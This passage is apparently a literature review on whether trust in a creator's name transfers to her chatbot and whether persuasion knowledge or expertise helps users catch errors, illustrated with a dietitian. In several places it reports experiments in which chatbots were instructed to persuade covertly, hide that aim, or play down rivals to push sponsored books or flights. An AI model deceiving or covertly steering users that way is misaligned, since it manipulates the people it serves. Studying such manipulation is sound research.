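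*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 people at a university that gave its staff and students a chatbot with the university's logo and colours. The chatbot's default model was GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, and the university hadn't trained it any further. Of the people surveyed, 116 regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT.

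These 116 people trusted the university's chatbot more, rating it 3.60 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT 3.08, a fairly large difference (0.73 standard deviations). They also reported noticing fewer made-up facts in its answers. Yet on a test of 50 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. Fifty questions are too few to show that the university's chatbot was worse, but the result gives no reason to think it was better.

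The logo is only one possible explanation for the difference in trust. The university kept chats out of model training, which is a good reason to trust it with private information. ChatGPT displayed a permanent warning that it could make mistakes, while the university showed one only on the login page. People also used ChatGPT more often, and more of them used it to search for information, so they may have had more chances to see it fail. When the researchers compared people who regularly used only one of the two chatbots, the difference disappeared.

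Another result counts more directly against trust transfer. If trust in the university had passed to its chatbot, the people who trusted the university most should have shown the largest preference for its chatbot over ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues found no sign of this (p = 0.44), although with 116 people they could have missed a small effect. People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, even though the university doesn't run it, which may be because some people are more trusting in general.

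The survey also asked how carefully people dealt with possible errors, for example whether they checked important information in outside sources. People reported almost the same caution with both chatbots, 4.18 out of 5 for the university's and 4.13 for ChatGPT. So they trusted one chatbot considerably more without reporting that they checked it less. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't strong, because the three questions about caution didn't correlate well with each other and people may claim to check more often than they do.

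There is less evidence about companies. Nordheim and colleagues, cited by Hannig and colleagues, found that customers' trust in a company influenced their trust in its service chatbot. But *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found only a weak correlation between reputation and trust (0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Once the analysis included other factors, such as how expert ChatGPT seemed and how easy it was to use, reputation no longer predicted trust.

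One interpretation is that students who have used ChatGPT for months judge it by their own experience, which fits Stewart and Zhang's point that transferred trust is initial trust. But reputation could also be part of why ChatGPT seems expert, in which case an analysis that holds perceived expertise constant would hide the effect of reputation.

### Can a copy lower trust?

The marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy (2025) surveyed 4,000 consumers in the US and UK and reported that 57% believe digital twins, or digital copies of creators, erode trust in creator content. Only 28% of the 1,000 creators in the survey agreed. These figures call for some caution because the agency makes its money from creator marketing and published them in a press release that also promotes its views on how brands should use AI. The agency also reported that 76% of consumers trust virtual influencers, who are entirely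 fictional, to recommend products, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of artificial personalities.

Even if the 57% figure is accurate, it measures what people think happens to trust, and they may react differently to a particular chatbot. It also concerns trust in creators' content in general. The nutrition writer's followers might well trust her posts less after she launches a chatbot and still believe what it tells them about protein.

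Academic research provides better evidence that AI involvement can reduce trust. *Social Media Clones* (2025) describes two earlier findings. Jakesch and colleagues found that people mistrusted Airbnb profiles they believed an AI had written, and Liu and colleagues found that people trusted the writer of an email less after learning that an AI had helped write it.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated how much they trusted a commenter, with different labels for who had produced the comment. Average trust was 3.69 with a human label, 2.93 with an AI label, and 2.83 with no label. It seems that the human label raised trust and the AI label didn't lower it. A label crediting a human and an AI together, with the human named first, scored 3.39.

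These findings are compatible with the experiments on digital twins, which make a different comparison. People tend to trust a copy less than a real person but more than an AI with nobody behind it. Pan's first experiment shows both differences for warmth, with the clone almost halfway between the real influencer and the invented character. The clone was much closer to the real influencer in credibility.

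How the chatbot affects the dietitian's trust therefore depends on what it replaces. If he used to email the writer and now gets replies from her chatbot, he will probably trust the replies less than before. But if he would otherwise have asked an anonymous chatbot about his patient, her name probably makes him trust the answer more.

### From trust ratings to checking

Almost all of these results are ratings or intentions, and it isn't safe to infer from them how much people check. For example, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people dealt with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Some of them saw warnings about the sycophancy or its effects. The warnings lowered trust in the AI's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations but had little effect on how susceptible people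 were to its advice. Such a small drop in trust might not be expected to change behaviour much anyway. A famous name could shift trust by more, and then behaviour might change too.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random, and recorded whether they checked the citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the useless citations, or people who already doubted the answers may have been more likely to check.

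The same method would work for the comparison proposed earlier, in which dietitians and novices see a subtly wrong answer with or without the writer's name.

A literature search found no study that makes this comparison or otherwise measures how trust in a creator and user expertise together affect scrutiny. Some studies come close. *Human vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Ham, 2025) applies the idea of agent knowledge to AI influencers, but the other factors it examines are interactivity and how human the influencer seems. The university survey included a short quiz about the university's chatbot, with questions such as whether the university had trained the models itself. People's scores made no significant difference to how they compared the chatbot with ChatGPT. But the quiz tested knowledge of only one product, and the survey relied on people's own reports of checking.

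There is no direct test, so we have to predict what the dietitian will do by combining evidence from people who differ from him in important ways. Some recognise a sales tactic but aren't asking for professional advice, while others are professionals working with an AI that has no famous name attached.

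## Does recognising persuasion protect people who find the source credible?

Followers of an influencer often know that she is selling them something and like her anyway, so influencer marketing is a good place to study people who recognise persuasion and still find its source credible. Pan, whose experiments compared AI clones with real influencers, also led a meta-analysis of this research, which pooled 1,531 results from 251 papers. Followers' responses to an influencer were closely related to her credibility and only weakly related to their persuasion knowledge. This suggests that spotting a tactic may not be enough to protect people, but correlations like these can mislead, and recognition made a large difference in at least one recent chatbot experiment.

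### Credibility and suspicion among followers

The table gives the average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Engagement means things like commenting on posts and sharing them.

| | Attitude | Engagement | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | 0.55 (0.51 to 0.60) | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.55) | 0.51 (0.47 to 0.56) |
| Persuasion knowledge | −0.15 (−0.32 to 0.02) | −0.20 (−0.39 to 0.01) | −0.17 (−0.36 to 0.03) |
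| Sponsorship disclosure | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.06) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |
| Followers' product knowledge | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44) | 0.29 (0.10 to 0.46) | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.45) |

Credibility shares about 30% of its variation with attitude, and persuasion knowledge shares about 2%, based on squaring the correlations. All three intervals for persuasion knowledge include zero, so on average it may make no difference. Credibility was also related to actual purchases (0.49), but the meta-analysis has no results on whether persuasion knowledge stops people from buying.

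A follower who already adores an influencer will probably rate both her honesty and the products she promotes highly, even if neither opinion caused the other. Experiments partly address this problem. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) pooled 135 experimental studies that compared influencers with other forms of endorsement, and found that influencers had a significant effect on engagement. Influencers therefore seem to cause some of the response, but their credibility may not be the reason.

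The results behind these averages also varied widely between studies. Pan and colleagues report an I² of 98% or 99% for each of the persuasion knowledge correlations, which means that almost all the variation among results is estimated to reflect real differences between studies rather than chance. An average of −0.15 could easily combine studies in which suspicion strongly put people off with others in which it had no effect or was even associated with a better opinion of the product.

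The type of platform may explain some of this. Persuasion knowledge had a correlation of −0.17 with attitude on platforms built around personal profiles, such as Facebook, and +0.17 on platforms built around shared interests, such as YouTube. Pan and colleagues found the same contrast between platforms people use for entertainment and those they use for information, and suggest that people looking for information expect some persuasion and mind it less. If so, a dietitian who goes to a chatbot for information might notice a plug for a protein powder and not mind it. But each positive figure is based on only three results, which is another reason, besides I², to be careful with them.

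Disclosing that a brand had paid for a post made followers more aware of the persuasion (a correlation of 0.36, from 33 results), but it had almost no relation to what they thought of the product or whether they meant to buy it. Pan and colleagues think followers may have come to accept these notices as routine. A notice might also make the influencer look honest, which would offset some of the suspicion.

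None of these outcomes is a mistake in itself. Someone who recognises an advertisement for a good blender and buys the blender hasn't been fooled. The meta-analysis measures how well influencers sell, not whether suspicious followers were any better at separating good products from bad ones.

### Followers who know the product

Pan and colleagues define product knowledge as how familiar and expert people feel about a product or brand, so its positive correlations may not mean that experts are easier to persuade. A runner who has owned four pairs of the same shoes would score highly, but she probably bought them because she likes the brand, and no one has tested whether she could spot a false claim about the soles. The dietitian's knowledge of kidney disease is different because it doesn't come with a fondness that would make him like a post.

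Pan and colleagues also estimated how these factors might affect each other, using a statistical model that is more useful for the hypothesis. In the model, product knowledge increases persuasion knowledge (a coefficient of 0.33) but also increases the influencer's credibility (0.19). Persuasion knowledge lowers credibility (−0.15) and attitude (−0.12), while credibility improves attitude (0.19).

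Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives product knowledge's indirect effect on attitude. This effect is about −0.04 through persuasion knowledge alone (0.33 × −0.12) and about +0.04 through credibility alone (0.19 × 0.19). A third path, through persuasion knowledge and then credibility, adds about −0.01. The total is close to zero because a follower who knows the product is better at seeing the pitch but also more willing to believe the person making it.

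The dietitian is in a similar position, because his expertise is part of the reason he trusts the writer.

The model can't establish which way the influence runs, though. A version in which credibility affects persuasion knowledge fitted the data about as well. In that version, people who trust an influencer are less likely to see her posts as persuasion, which is closer to what the hypothesis about experts requires. Neither version fitted especially well on RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit. The main model's RMSEA was 0.15, and researchers usually want less than about 0.08. The simple correlation between product knowledge and persuasion knowledge was also only 0.12, with an interval that included zero.

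### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing who learns about the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with their political chatbot, which argued for one of 60 British policies. The chatbot's influence was about 13 points out of 100. An AI label made no real difference to this, but a card that also showed people the chatbot's aim and instructions cut it roughly in half.

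The label failed even though 97.8% of the participants who saw it remembered it afterwards. It appeared as the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the chat and as a banner throughout. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

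An AI label may have more effect when readers can't already tell who wrote something. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling written political arguments as AI-generated could reduce their impact. Labels are therefore more promising on comments that a model writes in a creator's voice, which followers might take for her own words, than in a chat that followers already know is with a chatbot.

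The card gave people much more information. It warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, quoted them word for word, and named the exact position the chatbot would argue for. It also said the chatbot wasn't supposed to admit any of this.

People without the card averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of how aware they were of persuasion, somewhat above the midpoint, and the chatbot still persuaded them. The card raised awareness by 0.71 compared with the label alone. It also made people more likely to disagree openly with the chatbot, which 15.5% of those who saw it did at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw nothing. People who saw the card didn't become noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a card, so they weren't simply trying to end the chat.

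This is good evidence that people do not use their persuasion knowledge until they know the persuader's motive. The participants received no training in rhetoric and presumably knew as much about persuasion as the people in the other two groups, but they used more of that knowledge once they knew the chatbot's goal.

However, the card may not have made them better judges of the arguments. Using an automated fact-checking procedure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the card halved the influence of mostly true information. People may have been right to discount it, since true facts can still give a one-sided picture. But someone who comes to distrust a source in general may reject its good advice along with the bad. If the dietitian stopped believing anything the writer's chatbot told him about protein, he would reject its correct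 figures too, without having checked any of them against a guideline. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone looked anything up.

### Advertisements inside the answer

A chatbot under a creator's name is more likely to promote a protein powder than a government policy, so experiments on advertising are closer to the dietitian's case. Some chatbots already show advertisements. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Rufus had them before OpenAI announced its plans, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans, and says they don't influence the answers (OpenAI, 2026). Screenshots from May in NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* show a car advertisement labelled "sponsored" and set apart below the answer.

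Researchers have mostly tested promotion inside the chatbot's answer itself, which is harder to spot. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip. Some used a chatbot without advertisements, some used one that worked products into its answers, and some used one that did this but also showed a "sponsored" button that opened an explanation. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of the people shown the button didn't notice it, and only four clicked it.

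In the GPT-4o version, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible than the one with none. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references and concluded that the chatbot drew on credible sources. People in the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues made a similar mistake when they trusted answers with random citations. An advertisement that passes for a reference is worse than one that people overlook, because it gives them a false reason not to check.

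*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the largest of these experiments, measured what people chose. Using either a search page or a chatbot, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book they expected to receive. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were secretly "sponsored". Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of each person's guesses that were correct, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

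| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

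Putting the books in a chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large one. Most people didn't notice the persuasion. Only 22% of those who faced the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, though 80% of their guesses about which books it had pushed were correct. They knew what a sales pitch looks like, but it didn't occur to most people that they might be hearing one, as with the busy shoppers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments.

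The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but Salvi and colleagues found that praise didn't predict what people chose. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, so they can't be sure which of them worked. Still, most people's persuasion knowledge is about overselling, so this kind of pitch is less familiar to them. The dietitian would probably notice a chatbot that gushed about one protein powder, but might not notice one that described four others in a dull sentence each and mentioned that some people find them hard to digest.

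The experiment can't show that even book lovers are unable to protect themselves. Frequent reading doesn't make anyone an expert on the particular books in a catalogue of 5,495. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed the most obvious way to scrutinise them. And since any book might be sponsored, choosing a sponsored one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

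### Why a warning worked in one experiment and not in another

The labelled condition is harder to reconcile with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result. Participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and could see which ones, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant. Going by the standard errors, the true drop could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would remove only about a third of what the persuasive chatbot added over the search page, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card removed half of the persuasion.

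One likely reason is that the two warnings contained different information. A "Sponsored" label reveals that someone has an interest in the sale, but not that the chatbot will play down the other options. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained all of this and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so at least some of them must have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

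The participants in the two studies also faced different decisions. Most people have some opinion about a policy and can think of an objection to it. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar novels has few grounds for objecting to either and not much to lose, so she may reasonably take the sponsored one. An expert with good counterarguments should be more like the person discussing a policy, which is mildly encouraging for the dietitian. A direct test would be to give Salvi's shoppers a card like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, including any instructions to disparage rivals.

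Other evidence suggests that even a specific warning can fail when a chatbot's influence is more personal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the chatbot took people's side in a conflict from their own lives. A banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong barely changed how convinced they were that they were right, and made them no more willing to apologise or make amends.

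The banner also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and the researchers suggest the chatbot's influence may work partly through these feelings. If so, a follower's affection for a creator could survive a warning in the same way. But the banner was vaguer than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card. It warned that the chatbot *may* agree too readily, and a person can believe that and still think she is right in this quarrel.

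### A motive behind someone people like

A user who looks for a motive behind a creator-linked chatbot will usually start with the creator. The dietitian remembers that the nutrition writer doesn't take money for praise, so he stops looking. But the platform may have a motive, or a sponsor may have paid for a link. Even if his agent knowledge about the writer is entirely correct, he may still draw the wrong conclusion about the chatbot.

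Tang and colleagues found that some participants noticed the chatbot mentioning Coursera and LinkedIn Learning but didn't suspect advertising, because they assumed it had named them for being popular and trustworthy. A liked creator could prevent suspicion more effectively than a brand, since her followers already believe that she recommends things because they are good.

Suppose the creator's chatbot showed its instructions, and the dietitian read that it was supposed to mention a certain powder whenever a user asked about protein. He might react more strongly than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, who had no reason to expect better from a political campaign. He might also forgive it, because he believes the creator wouldn't have picked a bad powder. Pan and colleagues' results make the second reaction plausible, because credibility was more closely related to what followers did.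 But the chatbot experiments described here didn't use a creator whom participants already trusted, so we don't know which reaction is more common. They also involved only a single session. A follower who opens the same chatbot every morning would see the disclosure hundreds of times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to it.

Creators and platforms may also be reluctant to make advertisements obvious. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people made 18,576 judgements comparing chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They tended to prefer answers in which the advertisement was harder to notice. When it was labelled, they preferred it towards the end. A company that designs its chatbot around what users say they like could therefore drift towards advertisements that users don't notice, without intending to deceive anyone.

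A user who does suspect something can defend himself with little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on work by Wu and colleagues, who found that most of the 23 models they tested would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently steered them towards it. The new paper tested four short requests that an ordinary user could add. The most effective, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The dietitian could ask for a table of each powder's price and protein content, then use what he knows to choose.

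These tests were run on models, so they don't measure how many people would think to ask, and someone who trusts the writer has less reason to. Asking also helps only against steering, which is just one of the things that can go wrong. If the chatbot has made a mistake about the protein figure for a kidney patient, a table will contain the same wrong figure, and a card showing the chatbot's instructions would reveal nothing suspicious, because nobody told it to get the number wrong.

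## Do experts in the subject catch more of a chatbot's errors?

When a chatbot gets a protein figure wrong by accident, there is no sales tactic to recognise, so the dietitian has to rely on what he knows about nutrition. In most experiments with AI advice, people with more expertise in the subject follow wrong advice less often than novices, but they still follow a lot of it, and some also reject good advice. Participants in most of these experiments had to judge the advice, so we learn little about whether an expert would check an answer without being told to.

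### Trained tutors and crowd workers

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers, who are paid to take part in online studies. Both groups completed a short training module with examples, then judged whether a tutor had praised a student well. Good praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't count.

Each person then judged 20 pieces of praise without help, and 20 more in each of four rounds with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with highlights in the text, a written explanation, or both. The researchers made four of the 20 verdicts in each round wrong, but kept the first five correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI early on.

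The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer. The first row is a baseline from the round when they saw no verdict.

| Help from the AI | Tutors, AI wrong | Crowd workers, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Crowd workers, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
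| Verdict and explanation | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict, highlights and explanation | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

A wrong verdict on its own raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the crowd workers' by 22. The tutors did significantly better than the crowd workers in three of the four rounds with AI, but in the round with only a written explanation, the gap was small enough to be chance. This suggests that expertise may offer less protection with chatbots, which explain nearly everything they say in fluent prose.

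The right half of the table makes the tutors' resistance look less like expertise. When they saw only a verdict, their error rate was 9.5 percentage points lower than the crowd workers' where the AI was wrong, but 7.2 points higher where it was right. So to a large extent they disagreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Right verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones, so for every 20 judgements this extra disagreement prevented about 0.4 mistakes and caused about 1.2. Across all five rounds, the tutors were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the crowd workers and 80% for the AI's verdicts.

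It is also hard to call the tutors experts. Without AI, they were no better at the task than the crowd workers (69.6% against 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance). Their average age was 22, and the training module may have taught the crowd workers most of what they needed. The study therefore can't show what happens when one group really knows more, and it may have measured the tutors' confidence more than their knowledge. The dietitian, by contrast, knows a lot more about kidney patients than most of the writer's followers do.

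### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists are a better test, because years of practice make them better at reading images. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

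When the suggestion was right, experience made little difference. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the images correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, which is good evidence that expertise protects people, but they still got more than half of these images wrong.

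*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong much more often than a hospital would likely tolerate. The radiologists also came to trust the system through ten accurate suggestions it had made. The dietitian's trust may be stronger because it comes from years of reading the writer, but it has less to do with the chatbot.

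Not every study found a benefit from experience. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, an earlier pilot study of mammography, experienced readers made about as many errors as less experienced ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

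The most encouraging result for experts comes from a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial AI product that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm.

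The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times. The false alarms also led the inexperienced readers to recommend an MRI for 21 of these findings instead of nine, while the very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer than before. With only three people in each group, one unusually stubborn or gullible reader could change the result, but it agrees with the general pattern in Dratsch's experiment. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

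However, a false alarm is fairly easy for an expert to catch, because the AI marks the exact spot to check. An aneurysm that the AI fails to mark comes with no such prompt. Kim and colleagues report that many of their readers trusted the software to be sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. All three groups also read faster with the AI, the very experienced readers by about 23%. They must have saved some of that time because the AI directed them to the right places. But they may also have looked less carefully at everything else, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

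The subtle error in the dietitian's case is more like the unmarked aneurysm than the false alarm, because he can't tell from the figure of 1.0 grams per kilogram that it is the one to look up.

Experts can also notice an error and still follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) separately scored how radiology residents graded a breast image and what they recommended for the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had graded the image correctly still changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents gave the wrong grade but the right recommendation in only 4.3%.

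Two radiologists in Kim's experiment gave a plausible reason for doing this. They said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be real. A dietitian might feel similar pressure if his patient has also read the chatbot's answer and admires the writer. He would then have to explain why he disagrees with the writer, or at least with a chatbot that sounds like her.

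### Do knowledgeable people open the sources?

The radiologists had to look at every image, but a chatbot's user can accept an answer without checking it. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) recorded what people do when checking is optional. They gave 57 people a scripted conversation with a chatbot about coffee and heart health. Some people saw a scientific persona, which used statistics and referred to experts, and others saw a friendly one, which used jokes and emojis. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual error. Each answer came with two links to pages with accurate information, and the researchers logged who opened them.

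Of the 57 people, 38 opened no links, although they could earn a small bonus by answering questions about the topic correctly. The study's other finding is the closest thing in this literature to a test of the hypothesis about experts. People with high health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) checked the scientific chatbot less than the friendly one, while people with low health literacy checked it more.

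If knowledge protected people from being swayed by a credible manner, we would expect the opposite result. Degachi and colleagues suggest that health-literate people may respond more strongly to signs of medical authority because they already trust medical institutions more. They also suggest that people with low health literacy may have found the scientific answers hard to understand and opened the links for help. In that case, the extra clicks weren't attempts to check the answers, and half of the result has little to do with trust.

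The evidence is also weak. Only 17 people had low health literacy and 22 had high, and each group was split again between the two personas. Four people opened source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model assumes that the variance of these counts roughly equals their mean, but the variance was about 16 times larger, which tends to make chance differences look significant. The persona had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right or how often they agreed with the chatbot.

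Health literacy also differs from domain expertise. Degachi and colleagues measured it by asking people how easy they find tasks such as using information from a doctor, and they excluded anyone who already knew too much about coffee and the heart. Their most health-literate participants were probably confident, well-informed patients. The dietitian can compare a figure with a guideline he uses every week, which nobody in the experiment could do.

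Two older studies that Degachi and colleagues cite seem at first to contradict each other. Xuewei Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that people with lower health literacy put more trust in health information from social media and blogs, and less in information from specialists. This suggests that knowledge protects people, since those who know more would trust a typical influencer less to begin with. But Biro, Linder and Neyens found in 2023 that people with higher health literacy were more likely to trust an educational health chatbot. Users in that study also rated a chatbot with a nursing student persona as less usable than one with a doctor or nurse persona.

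Both findings make sense if health-literate people are selective about their sources and then rely on the ones they choose. Their knowledge would protect them from a footballer's views on protein, but much less from the chatbot of a doctor or of a writer who reads trials carefully, because a knowledgeable person has good reason to pick those creators.

### When experts reject good advice

Experts can also make mistakes by ignoring correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. In a study of three hospital departments, the radiologists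 in two of them stopped using the AI because its output was too demanding to deal with.

The paper also reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their minds. The advice was always sound. The AI advised some people on every decision and others on only some.

When the AI always gave advice, the people who rated their own financial expertise highest (about the top 30%) accepted its advice on the last two decisions only 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Some of these refusals did no harm, because every question had two good answers and the AI often recommended the one the person hadn't chosen. But in the later part of the experiment, self-rated experts whose first answer was poor accepted the AI's correction only 41.4% of the time.

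These "experts" were people who thought they were good with money. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, they accepted more of the advice it did give (53.3%), while other people accepted slightly less. Wolczynski and colleagues found that this difference depended on how competent people believed they were, with no evidence that it depended on their actual accuracy. The tutors in Chen's study fit this account quite well, since they also overruled the AI more often without being better at the task.

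Someone who ignores everything a chatbot tells him will never be misled by its errors, even though he hasn't checked anything. If an experiment scores only the final decision, his behaviour can easily look like vigilance, particularly if most of the AI's advice is wrong.

A creator's name might therefore sometimes help experts. If the dietitian tends to dismiss chatbots, the writer's name could get him to take a correct answer seriously. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the chatbot is right and whether he would have found the correct answer himself.

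### When the AI knows more than the expert

An expert's scrutiny is less useful when the AI is better at the subject than the expert, as now seems true in parts of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system asked questions and ordered tests to work through very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reached the right diagnosis in 83% of them, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

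Park Jeong-min (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 adds that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of the hard cases. Looking things up helped them a good deal but still left them far behind the AI system. Park also reports TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were generalists, while hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulations, and the study did not establish how real patients would fare.

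Even with these reservations, simple arithmetic shows how hard it is for a doctor to improve on an accurate AI. Suppose he reviews 100 answers, of which 83 are right. He raises the total only by correcting some of the 17 wrong answers, and lowers it whenever he replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If he spots half of the errors and always knows the correct diagnosis, he gains 8.5 cases, but he loses all of that if he also spoils slightly more than 10% of the right answers. The tutors who saw only a verdict were wrong in 20.6% of the cases the AI got right. A doctor who can solve only 36 of the 100 cases himself will often not know the correct diagnosis even after he spots an error, so he can spoil even fewer right answers before he lowers the total.

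The dietitian's check can still be useful. The doctor in this example replaces the AI's judgement with his own, but the dietitian can compare the chatbot's figure with a guideline, and he doesn't need to be cleverer than the chatbot to see that the two differ. Reference books help less with the hardest diagnoses, since they rarely contain the answer in a form that anyone can read off. An expert's check is probably most valuable for questions that have an authoritative answer he knows how to find and interpret.

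He may also know things that the chatbot doesn't. If his patient has been losing weight, a figure that would suit most people with early kidney disease could be wrong for her. Even an AI that reasons better than he does can't take her weight loss into account unless someone tells it.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to the writer's chatbot. Microsoft built MAI-DxO to gather evidence before it makes a diagnosis. The writer's chatbot answers a one-line question in her tone, perhaps using an old post as its source, and it might have instructions to mention a product. Users who hear that AI beats doctors could easily trust every chatbot more as a result, which would be another kind of trust transfer.

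Experts also miss things that an AI can help them catch. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had AI assistance. If an expert and an AI tend to miss different things, they can do better together than either can alone, but only if the expert forms their own view before deferring to the AI's.

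### Detecting an error and deciding to look for one

To catch a subtle error, the dietitian usually has to decide to check the answer and then recognise that it is wrong. His training clearly helps him recognise the error, but it may not help him decide to check, which is the step a trusted name is supposed to affect. The studies measured the two steps very unevenly.

| Study | Ability to detect an error | Decision to look for one |
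|---|---|---|
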